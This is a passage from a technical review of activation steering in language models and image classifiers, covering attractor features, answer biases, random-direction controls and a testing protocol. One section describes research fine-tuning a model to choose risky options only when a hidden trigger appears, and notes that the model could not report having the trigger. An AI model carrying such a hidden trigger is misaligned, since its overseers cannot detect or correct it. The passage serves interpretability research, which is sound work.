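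The benchmark questions are the better test because they have no apparent connection with refusal. O'Brien and colleagues found that the model refused none of them, even at a steering strength that cut the share of correct maths answers by more than half. The feature therefore did not make the model refuse every kind of input.

Since the model didn't refuse the benchmark questions, its lower accuracy must have another cause. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the feature is entangled with more general abilities. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. An accuracy of 36% could mean that the wrong answers were scattered over all the options, or that the model chose one letter for many questions. Only the second would indicate an attractor. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, but a count of how often the model chose each letter would.

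It is also unclear whether the drop in benchmark scores is specific to this feature, since a strong push along an unrelated direction might lower them just as much. A strong push alone does not make the model refuse, because clamping some other features at 12 did not increase refusals.

### Too weak, successful or too strong

Benchmark losses and refusals suggest that steering works only within a certain range of strengths. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped this range for three language models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They used 50 prompts and many strengths to steer toward 150 concepts, such as replying in capital letters or in the voice of a caring friend. Their vectors were either differences between average representations or the weights of a linear classifier, not SAE features.

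Another language model sorted the roughly 1.4 million replies into three groups:

- Steering was too weak if the reply did not show the concept.
- It was successful if the reply showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently.
- It was too strong if the reply no longer answered the prompt coherently.

The labels agreed well with human judges' labels on a sample of 600 replies. For the prompt "What is machine learning?" and the concept of using emojis, a successful reply defines machine learning and includes a few emojis. When steering is too strong, the reply becomes a long row of emojis.

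As the strength increased, fewer replies were too weak and more were too strong, while the share of successful replies rose and then fell. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of replies were successful, depending on the model and the type of vector. These percentages partly depend on which strengths Fan and colleagues tested, since a grid with many extreme values contains more failures.

Replies produced by an attractor feature would normally fall in the "too strong" group, because a reply that ignores the prompt can rarely answer it. An attractor might, for example, produce the same row of emojis for every prompt. But the group also includes incoherent replies that differ from prompt to prompt, so finding attractors would require comparing the failed replies with each other.

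Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the outcome of steering from the model's internal states during the first few generated tokens. It detected 87% to 93% of the cases in which steering was too strong. Most of its predictive power came from the first two tokens, so signs of excessive steering appear almost immediately. The classifier was less reliable at distinguishing successful steering from steering that was slightly too weak.

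The range of useful strengths, between too weak and too strong, was narrow for some concepts and wide for others. On two of the models, classifier-based vectors needed about 20 times the strength that difference vectors did. The results varied less between prompts than between concepts, which at first seems to support the idea that one vector can have much the same effect on many inputs.

### The same vector can have opposite effects

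In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found much larger differences between prompts. Braun tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 behaviours, each with its own set of questions. Every question has two possible answers, one of which matches the behaviour. For example, a question about preferring immediate rewards offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and the matching answer is to take the 10 dollars.

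For each behaviour, Braun ran 250 questions through the model with each of the two answers filled in, and computed the average difference between the resulting representations at layer 13. He added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions and measured the change in

m = logit of the matching answer − logit of the other answer

An increase in m means that steering worked as intended. On average, m rose, but it fell on about a third of the questions. The share of questions on which it fell ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. For the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, this share was 9.5% to 22.5%, depending on how Braun phrased the training prompts. For the six hardest, it was around half, as one would expect if the vector had no consistent effect.

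These reversals are evidence against the idea that a meaningful direction will easily become universal. Such a vector pushes many questions away from the matching answer, and it would have to overcome that effect to produce the matching answer on every question. Steering much more strongly might achieve this, but a random direction at that strength might too. However, the matching answer is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others, so a vector that always favoured "Yes" would also produce reversals, even though its effect was the same on every question.

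Braun found that two properties of the training examples help predict the reversals. Each question's representations with the two answers differ by a vector, and steering was more reliable when these vectors pointed in similar directions across questions. It was also more reliable when the matching and non-matching representations formed clearly separate groups along the steering direction. When neither holds, a single vector poorly summarises how the model represents the behaviour.

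Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but none was clearly better than the others. Depending on the kind, steering still moved the model's answers the wrong way on 29% to 43% of all questions. The resulting vectors for one behaviour could be nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Evidently, quite different directions can have similar average effects, so finding one direction that favours an answer does not show that it is the only one.

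The results of Braun and of Fan and colleagues are less contradictory than they seem. Both found large differences between steering targets. But Fan and colleagues recorded only which of three groups a whole reply belonged to, while Braun measured shifts between two answers, even those too small to change the answer. His method would therefore detect many differences between prompts that theirs would miss.

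The layer at which the vector is added may also matter. LeVi and colleagues steered at the final layer, where a vector changes the logits in nearly the same way for every input, and their concept directions changed almost every answer. Braun steered at layer 13 of 32, so many later layers could respond differently to the same vector depending on the question. The studies also differ in their models, vectors, questions and steering strengths, so the comparison is only suggestive. One could test the explanation by steering at several layers with the same questions and relative strength, and checking whether reversals become rarer at later layers.

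## Directions that act as a bias toward one answer

LeVi and colleagues steered two language models along a "desert" direction at the final layer, and the models began to answer "yes" when asked whether a piano is found in the desert. The steering may have made the models treat pianos as desert objects, or it may only have made the word "yes" more likely. How much these two explanations differ depends on the layer.

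### A push before the readout changes the bias terms

For a push just before a linear readout, we can regroup the formula for the logits:

z_k(h + αv) = w_k · h + (b_k + α w_k · v)

The term in brackets does not depend on the input, so adding αv to every representation gives the same logits as adding α w_k · v to each constant b_k instead.

After the softmax, the odds between outputs i and j are exp(z_i − z_j), so the push multiplies them by a fixed factor, exp(α(w_i − w_j) · v). In Bayesian terms, this changes the prior odds but not the evidence. Suppose the odds of "yes" against "no" are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Adding 2 to the "yes" logit multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The new odds are about 1.8 to 1, a probability of 65%. The same factor raises odds of 1 to 100 to only about 1 to 14, so the answer for that input is still "no". The push therefore never changes which of two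 inputs has the higher odds of "yes".

At this point in the network, every direction acts as a bias, even one computed from pictures of dragons. Most language models normalise the representation before the readout, so the size of the bias is not exactly the same for every input. But if the readout adds no constants, RMSNorm multiplies all the logits for an input by the same positive number, which cannot change which logit is largest.

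The distinction applies only in earlier layers, where the rest of the network can still combine the direction with the question. There, a direction that represents "found in the desert" could favour "yes" to the question "Is it found in the desert?" and "no" to "Is it absent from the desert?", whereas a bias direction would favour "yes" to both.

### Models lean toward some answers without steering

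Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of bias in GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. Their prompts contained a few film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new review to label. They replaced the new review with "N/A", which expresses no opinion. An unbiased model should have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

To correct for this, they divided each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input. A review then counts as positive only if its original score is above 61.8%. Dividing a probability by a constant is the same as subtracting a constant from its logit, so the correction is a bias push in the opposite direction. It raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. For one prompt, moving the threshold from 50% to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%, which suggests that the bias was about the same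 for every review.

GPT-3's bias differed between prompts, so the correction has to be recomputed for each one. The model favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, and favoured labels near the end of the prompt even more. One prompt with mostly positive examples led to nearly 90% negative predictions because the last example was negative. The model also favoured common words. In a task with 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

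An input meant to be content-free can also carry information that affects the answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a model judging whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the two texts match, which biases the model toward saying that one follows from the other. Subtracting this bias would add an error.

Newer models still have such biases. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewording questions into a yes/no format significantly changed the answers of five models in English, German and Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong biases in current models, some toward "yes" and others toward "no". An option's position also affects answers, although *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models were less affected and that asking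 for step-by-step reasoning helped almost all of them.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated models' bias toward the word "yes" from their opinions by asking ten models about moral dilemmas in two ways, for example whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it. Here p₊ is the probability that a model endorses the action when "yes" means endorsement, and p₋ is the probability that it does so when "no" means endorsement. The difference p₊ − p₋ measures the pull toward "yes" on a scale from −1 to 1, and a consistent opinion cancels out. If a model says "yes" to "approve" 90% of the time and to "oppose" 80% of the time, p₊ is 0.9, p₋ is 0.2 and the pull is 0.7.

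Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first in the list of options. Reversing the order showed that −0.70 of this was a lean toward the word "no" and −0.21 was a lean toward the last option. Huang cautions that these figures rest on fewer usable replies than planned. With reasoning on, the total was 0.70 closer to zero.

### Locating a lean in a direction

These experiments measure answers, so they do not show where in a network the bias arises. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for its source in reward models, which score answers during the training of other language models. All five reward models favoured some answer positions over others in multiple-choice questions, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

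For each bias, they computed a direction p of length one from the difference between two average representations just before the reward is read out. They then removed each representation's component along it:

h → h − (p · h)p

This significantly reduced the differences between positions in three of the five models. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Adding a constant vector would not have worked here, because with a linear readout it changes every reward by the same amount, so the same answer still gets the highest reward. Removing p · h works because it differs between answers. The direction is therefore a feature that tracks position and that the readout wrongly rewards, not a bias direction in the sense above. Fein and colleagues could not use this method to stop reward models from agreeing with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users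 who were right or causing other problems.

Language models also have position preferences when they write multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) groups representations by where the correct answer will go, and uses the difference between two group averages as a steering vector. These representations come from the text of the question, which precedes the options, so directions for answer position can also appear before the model chooses a letter.

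### Answer biases inside steering vectors

A vector meant to represent a behaviour can also contain a bias toward one answer. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 sets of questions on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using the same kind of vector that Braun later studied. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The slope of a straight line fitted to these values is the vector's "steerability". A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

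The slope depended on whether the matching answer was A or B and, where relevant, "Yes" or "No", even though both were balanced when the vectors were computed. One would expect balancing to cancel any push toward a particular letter or word. Steering generally worked better when the matching answer was "Yes". The letters had no such trend, since some behaviours were easier to steer toward A and others toward B.

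An answer bias can look like unreliable steering. In a simple model, the slope is c + t when the answer that matches the behaviour is "Yes" and c − t when it is "No", where c is the effect of the behaviour and t is the answer bias. If c = 0.5 and t = 2, the slopes are 2.5 and −1.5. Their average on a balanced test set is 0.5, which looks like weak success even though steering moves half the questions the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of slopes for several behaviours that were hard to steer. In many of the least reliable sets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the questions.

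If other differences between questions add a variance of σ², the answer word accounts for t² / (t² + σ²) of the total variance. With t = 2 and σ = 1, that is 80%. In the real data, letters and words explained a large part of the variance for some behaviours but left most of it unexplained for others. Answer bias is therefore only part of the reason steering is unreliable.

Content-free calibration cannot remove this bias. It subtracts a constant from the "Yes" logit, but the bias grows in proportion to the steering strength, so the correction would have to grow with it.

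### How a constant push can have a conditional effect

Ordinary training can also produce a constant push. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B (trained it further) on narrow tasks. In one task, the model learned to choose the risky option in various scenarios, without labels showing which option was risky. Afterwards it could identify itself as risky.

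They used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the existing weights, on a single layer. They then compared the vectors this addition contributed at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs had an absolute cosine close to 1, so the addition contributed vectors along nearly the same line in both texts.

Absolute cosines ignore the sign and length of the vectors, so they alone don't show that the push is constant. But Wang and colleagues also trained a single steering vector from scratch, and it matched or beat LoRA on the tasks without a hidden trigger. For the risk task, they added it only at the last token before the answer. In a version that trained the model to be safe, the direction extracted from LoRA raised the logits of words such as "cautious" and "lowering", which suggests that it represents a concept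 and not just a preference for one letter.

In another task, the model had to choose the risky option only if the prompt contained a trigger. A vector at the last token made the model do this almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, even though the vector was the same with and without the trigger.

Attention can explain this. To decide how much to read from an earlier token t, the last token computes a query W_Q h and compares it with that token's key k_t. Leaving normalisation aside, the push changes the score to

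(W_Q h) · k_t + (W_Q v) · k_t

The second term depends on which tokens are in the prompt. Suppose five tokens start with equal scores, so each has an attention weight of 20%. If v matches the trigger's key and adds 4 to its score, the trigger's weight rises to 93%, and the last token mostly receives the information the trigger carries, such as a tendency toward risk. If the prompt has no trigger, v doesn't raise any score much more than the others, so it has little effect.

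Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the steered model's last-token queries with those from the original model at all layers. The trigger stopped working, though they call the evidence preliminary. When asked, the model also failed to recognise that it had a trigger, so it had learned the behaviour without the self-knowledge they were looking for.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports a similar result. Its steering vector is a fine-tuned model's average representation minus the base model's, computed only on prompts without cues. On other prompts that did contain cues, the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave in to them ("caving") 18% of the time without steering and 87% to 88% of the time when steered with the vector at layers 12 and 14. A random control vector of about the same length left the rate at 17% to 18%.

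With this vector, the answer depends on the cue, so the vector is neither a bias toward one answer nor an attractor feature, which would make diverse inputs produce the same output. Another vector, computed from prompts that were not multiple-choice, had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with this one but raised caving only to 28%, so two directions can evidently be similar without having similar effects.

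### Reversing the question and swapping the options

Reversing the question or swapping the options can separate a concept from an answer bias. For example, before steering, the model should answer "yes" when asked whether a piano is absent from the desert. A concept direction should change that answer to "no", whereas a bias toward "yes" should leave it unchanged.

Reversal alone can miss a bias, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. In Huang's study, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a pull of only −0.08 on reversed yes/no questions. But when the options were neutral letters, it had a preference of 0.42 for the letter that affirmed the question. A pull away from the word "yes" may have hidden this preference in the yes/no questions.

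Combining both changes gives four forms of the question. The table shows which letter each kind of direction should favour. The last column gives the change in A's logit minus the change in B's for an invented vector, assuming the effects add. This vector has a concept effect of 1, a preference for A of 2 and a preference for affirming of 3.

| Question | Options | Desert concept | Preference for A | Preference for affirming | Change |
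|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the desert? | A yes, B no | A | A | A | +6 |
| Found in the desert? | A no, B yes | B | A | B | −2 |
| Absent from the desert? | A yes, B no | B | A | A | +4 |
| Absent from the desert? | A no, B yes | A | A | B | 0 |

Judged by the first form alone, the vector seems to be a strong desert direction. To recover the concept effect, we reverse the sign of the change wherever the concept favours B and take the average, which is (6 + 2 − 4 + 0) / 4 = 1. The same calculation gives 2 and 3 for the other two columns. If A always comes first, the preference for A could also be a preference for the first position. Huang separates the two preferences by printing the options in both orders, which makes eight forms.

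Comparing logits is better than comparing final answers, because a strong preference for one option can hide a bias. Huang found that the bias had no visible effect on the probabilities in dilemmas where a model strongly favored one option, and the largest effect where the options were almost tied. Gemini 3 Flash looked nearly unbiased on one measure partly because only three dilemmas were close enough to a tie for a bias to show.

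LeVi and colleagues do not report reversing the question or swapping the options. But they steered at the final layer, so a vector that favours "yes" over "no" for the original question must also do so for the reversed one. The flips to "yes" therefore cannot show that the models came to represent pianos as desert objects.

In Llama, the directions for the desert question and the Bob riddle were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04, yet each changed almost every answer to "yes". Both could still be acting as a bias toward "yes", because perpendicular vectors can each have a component along w_yes − w_no even if they have nothing else in common. The prompt injection direction is a partial counterexample to this explanation, since it also came from contrasting "yes" with "no" answers but never produced a "yes". It may have pushed less toward "yes", or "no" may have started with a larger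 lead on that question.

Repeating the experiment with directions computed and added at a middle layer would make the reversal informative. The test should use items that the unsteered model answers consistently in both forms. Otherwise, if the model mishandles the word "absent", a real concept direction could look like an answer bias.

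## How to test whether a direction is an attractor

None of the experiments above tested a single direction against all three conditions for an attractor feature. Some tracked the common output but used no random directions, and others used random directions but counted only how many predictions changed. The protocol below combines the two methods. It suits image classifiers and language models that choose from a fixed set of answers. Free text also requires a rule for which replies count as the same.

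### The protocol

The experimenter should fix not only the grouping of outputs but also the layer, the token positions, the strengths and the pass mark before steering anything. The test then has five steps:

1. Run the unsteered network on a large pool of inputs and group them by prediction. Take the same number from each of many groups. Use a few inputs to find the output that the direction leads to, and leave out of the main test any input that already gets this output.
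2. Measure the length of the representations at the chosen layer and positions, and express each strength as a multiple of the median length. Steps that double, from about 0.1 to 5, should run from no visible effect to collapse.
3. At each strength, fill in a table with a row for each source class and a column for each steered output. Compute the dominance ratios and the entropy from the column totals.
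4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random directions, with other features and with the direction's sign reversed.
5. Repeat the comparison on new inputs, preferably from source classes that played no part in choosing the direction.

If q_k is the share of inputs that get output k after the push, the entropy is

H = −Σ q_k log q_k

and exp(H) is the effective number of outputs, the same measure that Bereska and colleagues applied to features. It shows when a push narrows many outputs down to a handful, which D_1 alone can miss.

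The full table is still necessary, because a total of 60% "lantern" could come from 60% of every source class, or from all the animals and plants and none of the vehicles and instruments.

Sampling each coordinate from a normal distribution and scaling the result to length one gives a random direction. A candidate chosen in advance that is no different from 50 random directions has a 1 in 51 chance of beating them all. Among 1,000 features that behaved like random directions, about 20 would beat all 50. A fair comparison for the best of 1,000 features is therefore the best of 1,000 random directions. Testing that many directions takes a lot of compute, which is one reason to shorten the list first with predictors computed before steering.

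Steering with other features from the same dictionary shows whether the candidate is unusual or whether features in general cause collapse sooner than random directions do. Reversing the sign should normally lead to a different output. If v and −v both lead to "lantern", the network may respond to the pattern regardless of its sign, as the classifiers studied by Jetley and colleagues did. Or it may produce "lantern" in response to any disturbance, in which case many random directions will lead to "lantern" too. With yes/no questions, one should also reverse the wording, because a bias toward "yes" would otherwise pass the test.

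### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter wants to test two features of an image classifier, A and B. In a small trial, A led to the output "lantern", so she takes 40 images from each of five source classes, using only images that the network does not label "lantern". Dominance is a matter of degree, so she sets a cutoff in advance. A feature passes if its D_1 reaches 80% at some strength where no random direction exceeds 40%.

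At half the typical representation length, feature A gives these results:

| Source class | Lantern | Source class kept | Other output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Truck | 35 | 4 | 1 |
| Tulip | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Violin | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Pizza | 34 | 5 | 1 |

In total, 180 of the 200 images become "lantern", so D_1 is 90%. If the two images in the last column have different labels, the effective number of outputs has fallen from 5 to about 1.7. Even the most resistant class, pizza, loses 85% of its images to "lantern". The experimenter then runs the sweep for both features and for 50 random directions, and records D_1 each time:

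| Strength (multiple of typical length) | Feature A | Feature B | Median random direction | Highest random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 41% | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 23% | 22% | 31% |
| 1 | 99% | 29% | 27% | 46% |
| 2 | 100% | 66% | 61% | 93% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Feature A passes at 0.5. Feature B also sends nearly every image to one label, but only at a strength of 4, where the random directions do the same. If the experimenter had tested only at 4, she would have seen both features collapse the outputs and could not have told them apart, while a test only at 0.25 would have made A look like a minor influence. The rise from 41% to 90% occurs because images have different capture thresholds.

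The remaining checks test for other explanations. Steering with A's sign reversed, at a strength of 0.5, gives a D_1 of 24% and sends no images to "lantern". The highest D_1 among 20 other features is 38%, so A is not typical of its dictionary. On 200 images from five new source classes, A still sends 87% to "lantern". The experimenter can now call A an attractor feature for this network, layer and range of images, but she hasn't shown that the network uses A to recognise lanterns.

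### Steering grids

The closest published equivalent to this protocol is in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026). Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it is most active, then confirm the name by steering with it at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen think this test is too narrow. In their grid, they steer with one feature, several features added together, and a random direction, each at a range of positive and negative strengths.

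They tried the method on small language models' tendency to repeat a few words when answering open questions. When asked what fascinates it, for example, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct keeps returning to words such as "consciousness", "existence" and "reality". They call this "register collapse" rather than an "attractor" because they have not shown that the model behaves like a dynamical system. They then ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on such answers than on other text, and steered with these features on three open questions and three practical requests: a recipe for tomato soup, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre.

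One feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active where the model wrote that it has no personal feelings. The table gives the share of replies that contained a disclaimer when the model answered questions about its own nature.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Suppressing the feature at −1000 and amplifying it at +500 both remove the disclaimers. A researcher who looked only at −1000 would conclude that the label is right. At +500, the model instead describes itself as deep in contemplation, but most of those replies are degraded. Only 12 of 96 had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

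Gemma-2-2B-it gave a cleaner example. At a strength of −200, a feature with a similar label made the model speak as "we" in every reply, up from 6%, and 89% of the replies stayed free of repetition. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, so most replies contained both the disclaimer and the "we". This looks more like an added behavior than a complete switch. A test at one positive strength would have missed the effect, because the disclaimer rate did not change at +100 or +200.

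The two models also show why the unit of strength matters. The average representation in Qwen had a length of 1,577 on the prompts but only about 840 on the generated text, so a push of 1,000 is 63% of the prompt average and 119% of the generated-text average. A perpendicular push of 63% should lengthen a representation by 18%, but the measured increase was 57%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the gap to the shorter representations of generated text. A few very long representations can also inflate an average, so it is safest to use the median and report the measured change in length.

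#### A decision rule applied to 50 features

To find out how common such switches are, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen wrote down a decision rule before generating the data. For each feature they listed marker words, nouns that recurred in the texts on which it was most active. A feature counted as switching if, at some strength, all of the following held:

- The share of replies with a marker word was at least 30 percentage points below its peak.
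- Fewer than 10% of the replies were broken, meaning very short or full of immediate repetitions.
- The unsteered model found the replies less than twice as surprising per token as its own.

A test of the rule covered the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen, with 48 replies per feature at each of five strengths, for 12,000 replies in total. The rule classed 38 features as steady or flat and 11 as breaking down, and flagged one. The flagged feature's replies were strings of single words separated by commas. The detector for broken text had missed them because no word appeared twice in a row.

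The rule also failed to flag the self-disclaimer feature that had prompted the study. That feature's marker words became more common at +500, and the replies were 6.8 times as surprising under the unsteered model. This exposes a flaw in the third criterion, which passes repetitive text because it is easy to predict and rejects coherent changes of style because they are inherently surprising. Fixing a rule in advance stops researchers from adjusting it to fit the results, but the rule can still be a bad one. A trial on a few known cases would have revealed the problem before the main run.

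For the same reason, the null result is weak evidence of how rare switches are. When the push was strong enough to change the style in Qwen, the amplified replies that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked had 16% to 46% of their normal variety of words, so there was hardly any coherent text to search for a switch. The usual detectors found almost no broken replies in the same cases. Looking for an attractor in such text would also require comparing the replies across prompts.

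#### Several features at once

The grid's second kind of push adds three nearly perpendicular features together. In Qwen, these were the features for self-disclaimers, philosophy of mind and wonder. At +500, 89% of the replies to the three practical requests contained "consciousness", "reality", "existence" or "philosophy", compared with 3% without steering. The figure for the open questions was also 89%. The topic therefore no longer depended on the type of request, which is similar to the effect of an attractor feature, but every reply to the practical requests contained repetition.

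Most of the combination's apparent advantage over the philosophy feature alone came from its longer vector. The combination adds three perpendicular directions, which makes its vector 1.91 times as long as a single direction's. At +500, the philosophy feature alone put these words into none of 45 replies. At +1000, which distorts the representation about as much as the combination does, the words appeared in 56% of replies. On one side of the sweep in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, matching the length removed the combination's advantage almost entirely.

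### What random directions do

Random directions are the main control in the protocol, but published results on them seem to conflict. In some studies they have almost no effect, while in others most of them have a visible effect.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents the speaker when it answers as itself, plays a character or writes a story. They steered with one SAE feature at a time, at plus and minus twice its peak activation, and collected 72 replies to 12 prompts for each feature. They divided the replies into six groups of 12 by prompt type and steering sign. Another language model, acting as judge, compared the steered replies with unsteered ones and described any consistent change. A feature passed if the judge found its effect in at least 10 of the 12 replies in at least two groups.

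They then put 50 random directions per layer through the same steps, with lengths drawn from those used for the features. Of these, 72% passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22, so passing such a filter is not evidence that a direction is meaningful.

Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no effect that was consistent across at least four groups, compared with 21% to 26% of the features. A few random directions gave the text a recognisable tone, such as "melancholic", but none made a character or narrator behave like the AI assistant, the effect Danilov and colleagues cared about most.

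This absence is weaker evidence at the later layers, because the assistant effect was rare among the real features too. It appeared in 8 of 108 at layer 9, 5 of 225 at layer 17 and 2 of 196 at layer 22. If the random directions that passed had produced it at the same rates, the chance of seeing none would have been about 6% at layer 9, 51% at layer 17 and 81% at layer 22, and under 3% over all three layers combined. The control therefore works overall, but almost entirely because of layer 9.

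When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed their three Qwen features together, the model sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, under headings like "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". This happened in 7 of 72 replies. For comparison, they tested 50 random directions that distorted the representation by the same amount. Their detector flagged only 6 of those 2,400 replies, and most were false alarms such as "fiscal year (FY)". Five other sets of three features, matched for length, produced no such text in 360 replies.

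Whether random directions do less damage than features depends on the model and the kind of damage measured. The random directions produced broken replies of the ordinary kind 8.5% of the time, about twice as often as the three features together (4.2%), and reduced the variety of words by a third. In Llama, however, when the push was negative, replies to the practical requests broke down 21% of the time with three features together, 12.5% with one, and never with random directions.

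*Angular Steering*, which rotates representations within a plane instead of adding a vector, found that rotating within fully random planes had little effect in five of six models. A likely reason is that a typical representation with 4,096 coordinates has only about 2% of its length in a random plane, so rotating that part through any angle moves the representation by at most about 4% of its length. An added vector, by contrast, can be any length.

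At the other extreme, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found that random directions can steer a model successfully on several tasks, although they generally do worse than directions computed from examples. Their method keeps the direction d fixed in each layer but learns how strongly to push at every token:

h → h + (c · h + c_0) d

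Training adjusts the vector c and the constant c_0 on about ten worked examples of the task, so the push can be strong in one context, absent in another and negative in a third. It acts after every layer. Much of the information about the task is in c rather than d. A random direction with a learned strength can therefore do much more than the same direction at a fixed strength, and would be an unfairly strong control for a fixed push.

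Set side by side, the results on added vectors look less contradictory:

| Study | Push | What counted as an effect | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danilov and colleagues | Fixed, one layer | Any consistent change | 40–72% of directions |
| Danilov and colleagues | Fixed, one layer | Assistant-like behaviour | No directions |
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, Qwen | Fixed, one layer | Invented codes | 0.25% of replies |
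| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, Qwen | Fixed, one layer | Broken replies | 8.5% of replies |
| Hsu and colleagues | Learned, every layer | Success at a task | Effective on several tasks |

Much of the disagreement comes from the outcome measure. A strong push in a random direction nearly always changes something, but it rarely causes a specific change that researchers named beforehand. An attractor test falls between these two measures because it requires one common output across inputs, but for random directions that output can be anything. A fair test should include this allowance so that random directions have a real chance of matching the candidate.

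The strength of the push and the layer where it is applied also matter. In Qwen, the random pushes were about 1.2 times as long as a typical representation, judging by how much they changed its length and angle. That is well into the range where a loss of quality is likely. Danilov and colleagues scaled their pushes to the features' peak activations, so the strength relative to the representation's length may have varied between layers. The pass rate fell from 72% at layer 9 to 40% at layer 22, either because fewer layers remained to amplify the disturbance or because the push was relatively weaker. Expressing all strengths relative to the representation's length would help separate these explanations.

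### Pushes that leave the natural range

A direction can pass every step of the protocol and still reveal little about how the network handles ordinary inputs. One reason is that steering with it may create representations that no ordinary input produces.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer 28 representations of all questions with the same answer. The seven averages, one for each day, lie in order around a loop. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through them, then moved the representation from one day to another either along the curve or along a straight line.

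If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, in a region where no question puts the representation. The curve passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. In the model's answers, probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along straight lines. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words was higher than that of any single day.

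To measure how unnatural the answers were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary answer probabilities. For each point on a path, they computed the distance from the steered probabilities p to the nearest point q on that curve,

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(p_i q_i)

which is zero when p and q are identical, and averaged it over the path.

| Task | Along the curve | Along straight lines |
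|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight paths were about 2.8 times as far from ordinary answers. The same effect was visible in a small video model that predicts the position of a car. On the straight path, the car became blurred and then jumped to its destination.

These straight lines connect two natural points, so even they return to natural representations at the end. The push in an attractor test has no such endpoint, so as α grows, the representation moves further from any that occurred in training. The direction still counts as an attractor feature if the outputs collapse to one, but that common output may be caused by an unusual representation that has nothing to do with the concept the direction is named after.

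A simple check is to record v · h, the representation's component along the direction, for many ordinary inputs. If it ranges from 0 to 8, a push that causes collapse at 10 is only slightly outside the normal range, while one that causes collapse only at 80 is far outside it. This check is incomplete because a value can be normal for the direction but occur in a combination with other features that never arises naturally. This happens in the middle of the loop of weekdays, where each coordinate has an ordinary value on its own.

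### Pathways the network does not normally use

Another risk is that the push works through a connection that the researcher's method created. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where this certainly happens.

One thought experiment starts with an ordinary language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the key is" but "the keys are"). At some layer, one direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The thought experiment adds a single neuron to that layer, which is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model writes exactly the same text as the old one.

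Now consider a direction halfway between the neuron's axis and the verb direction. In an invented example, the first coordinate is the gender neuron and the second is the verb direction, where a positive value gives a plural verb. "The man" has the representation (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" has (1, −0.5), so both get "is". The halfway direction is u = (1, 1)/√2. A common way to test what a direction does is to take its value from one input and insert it into another:

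h_man → h_man + (u · h_woman − u · h_man) u

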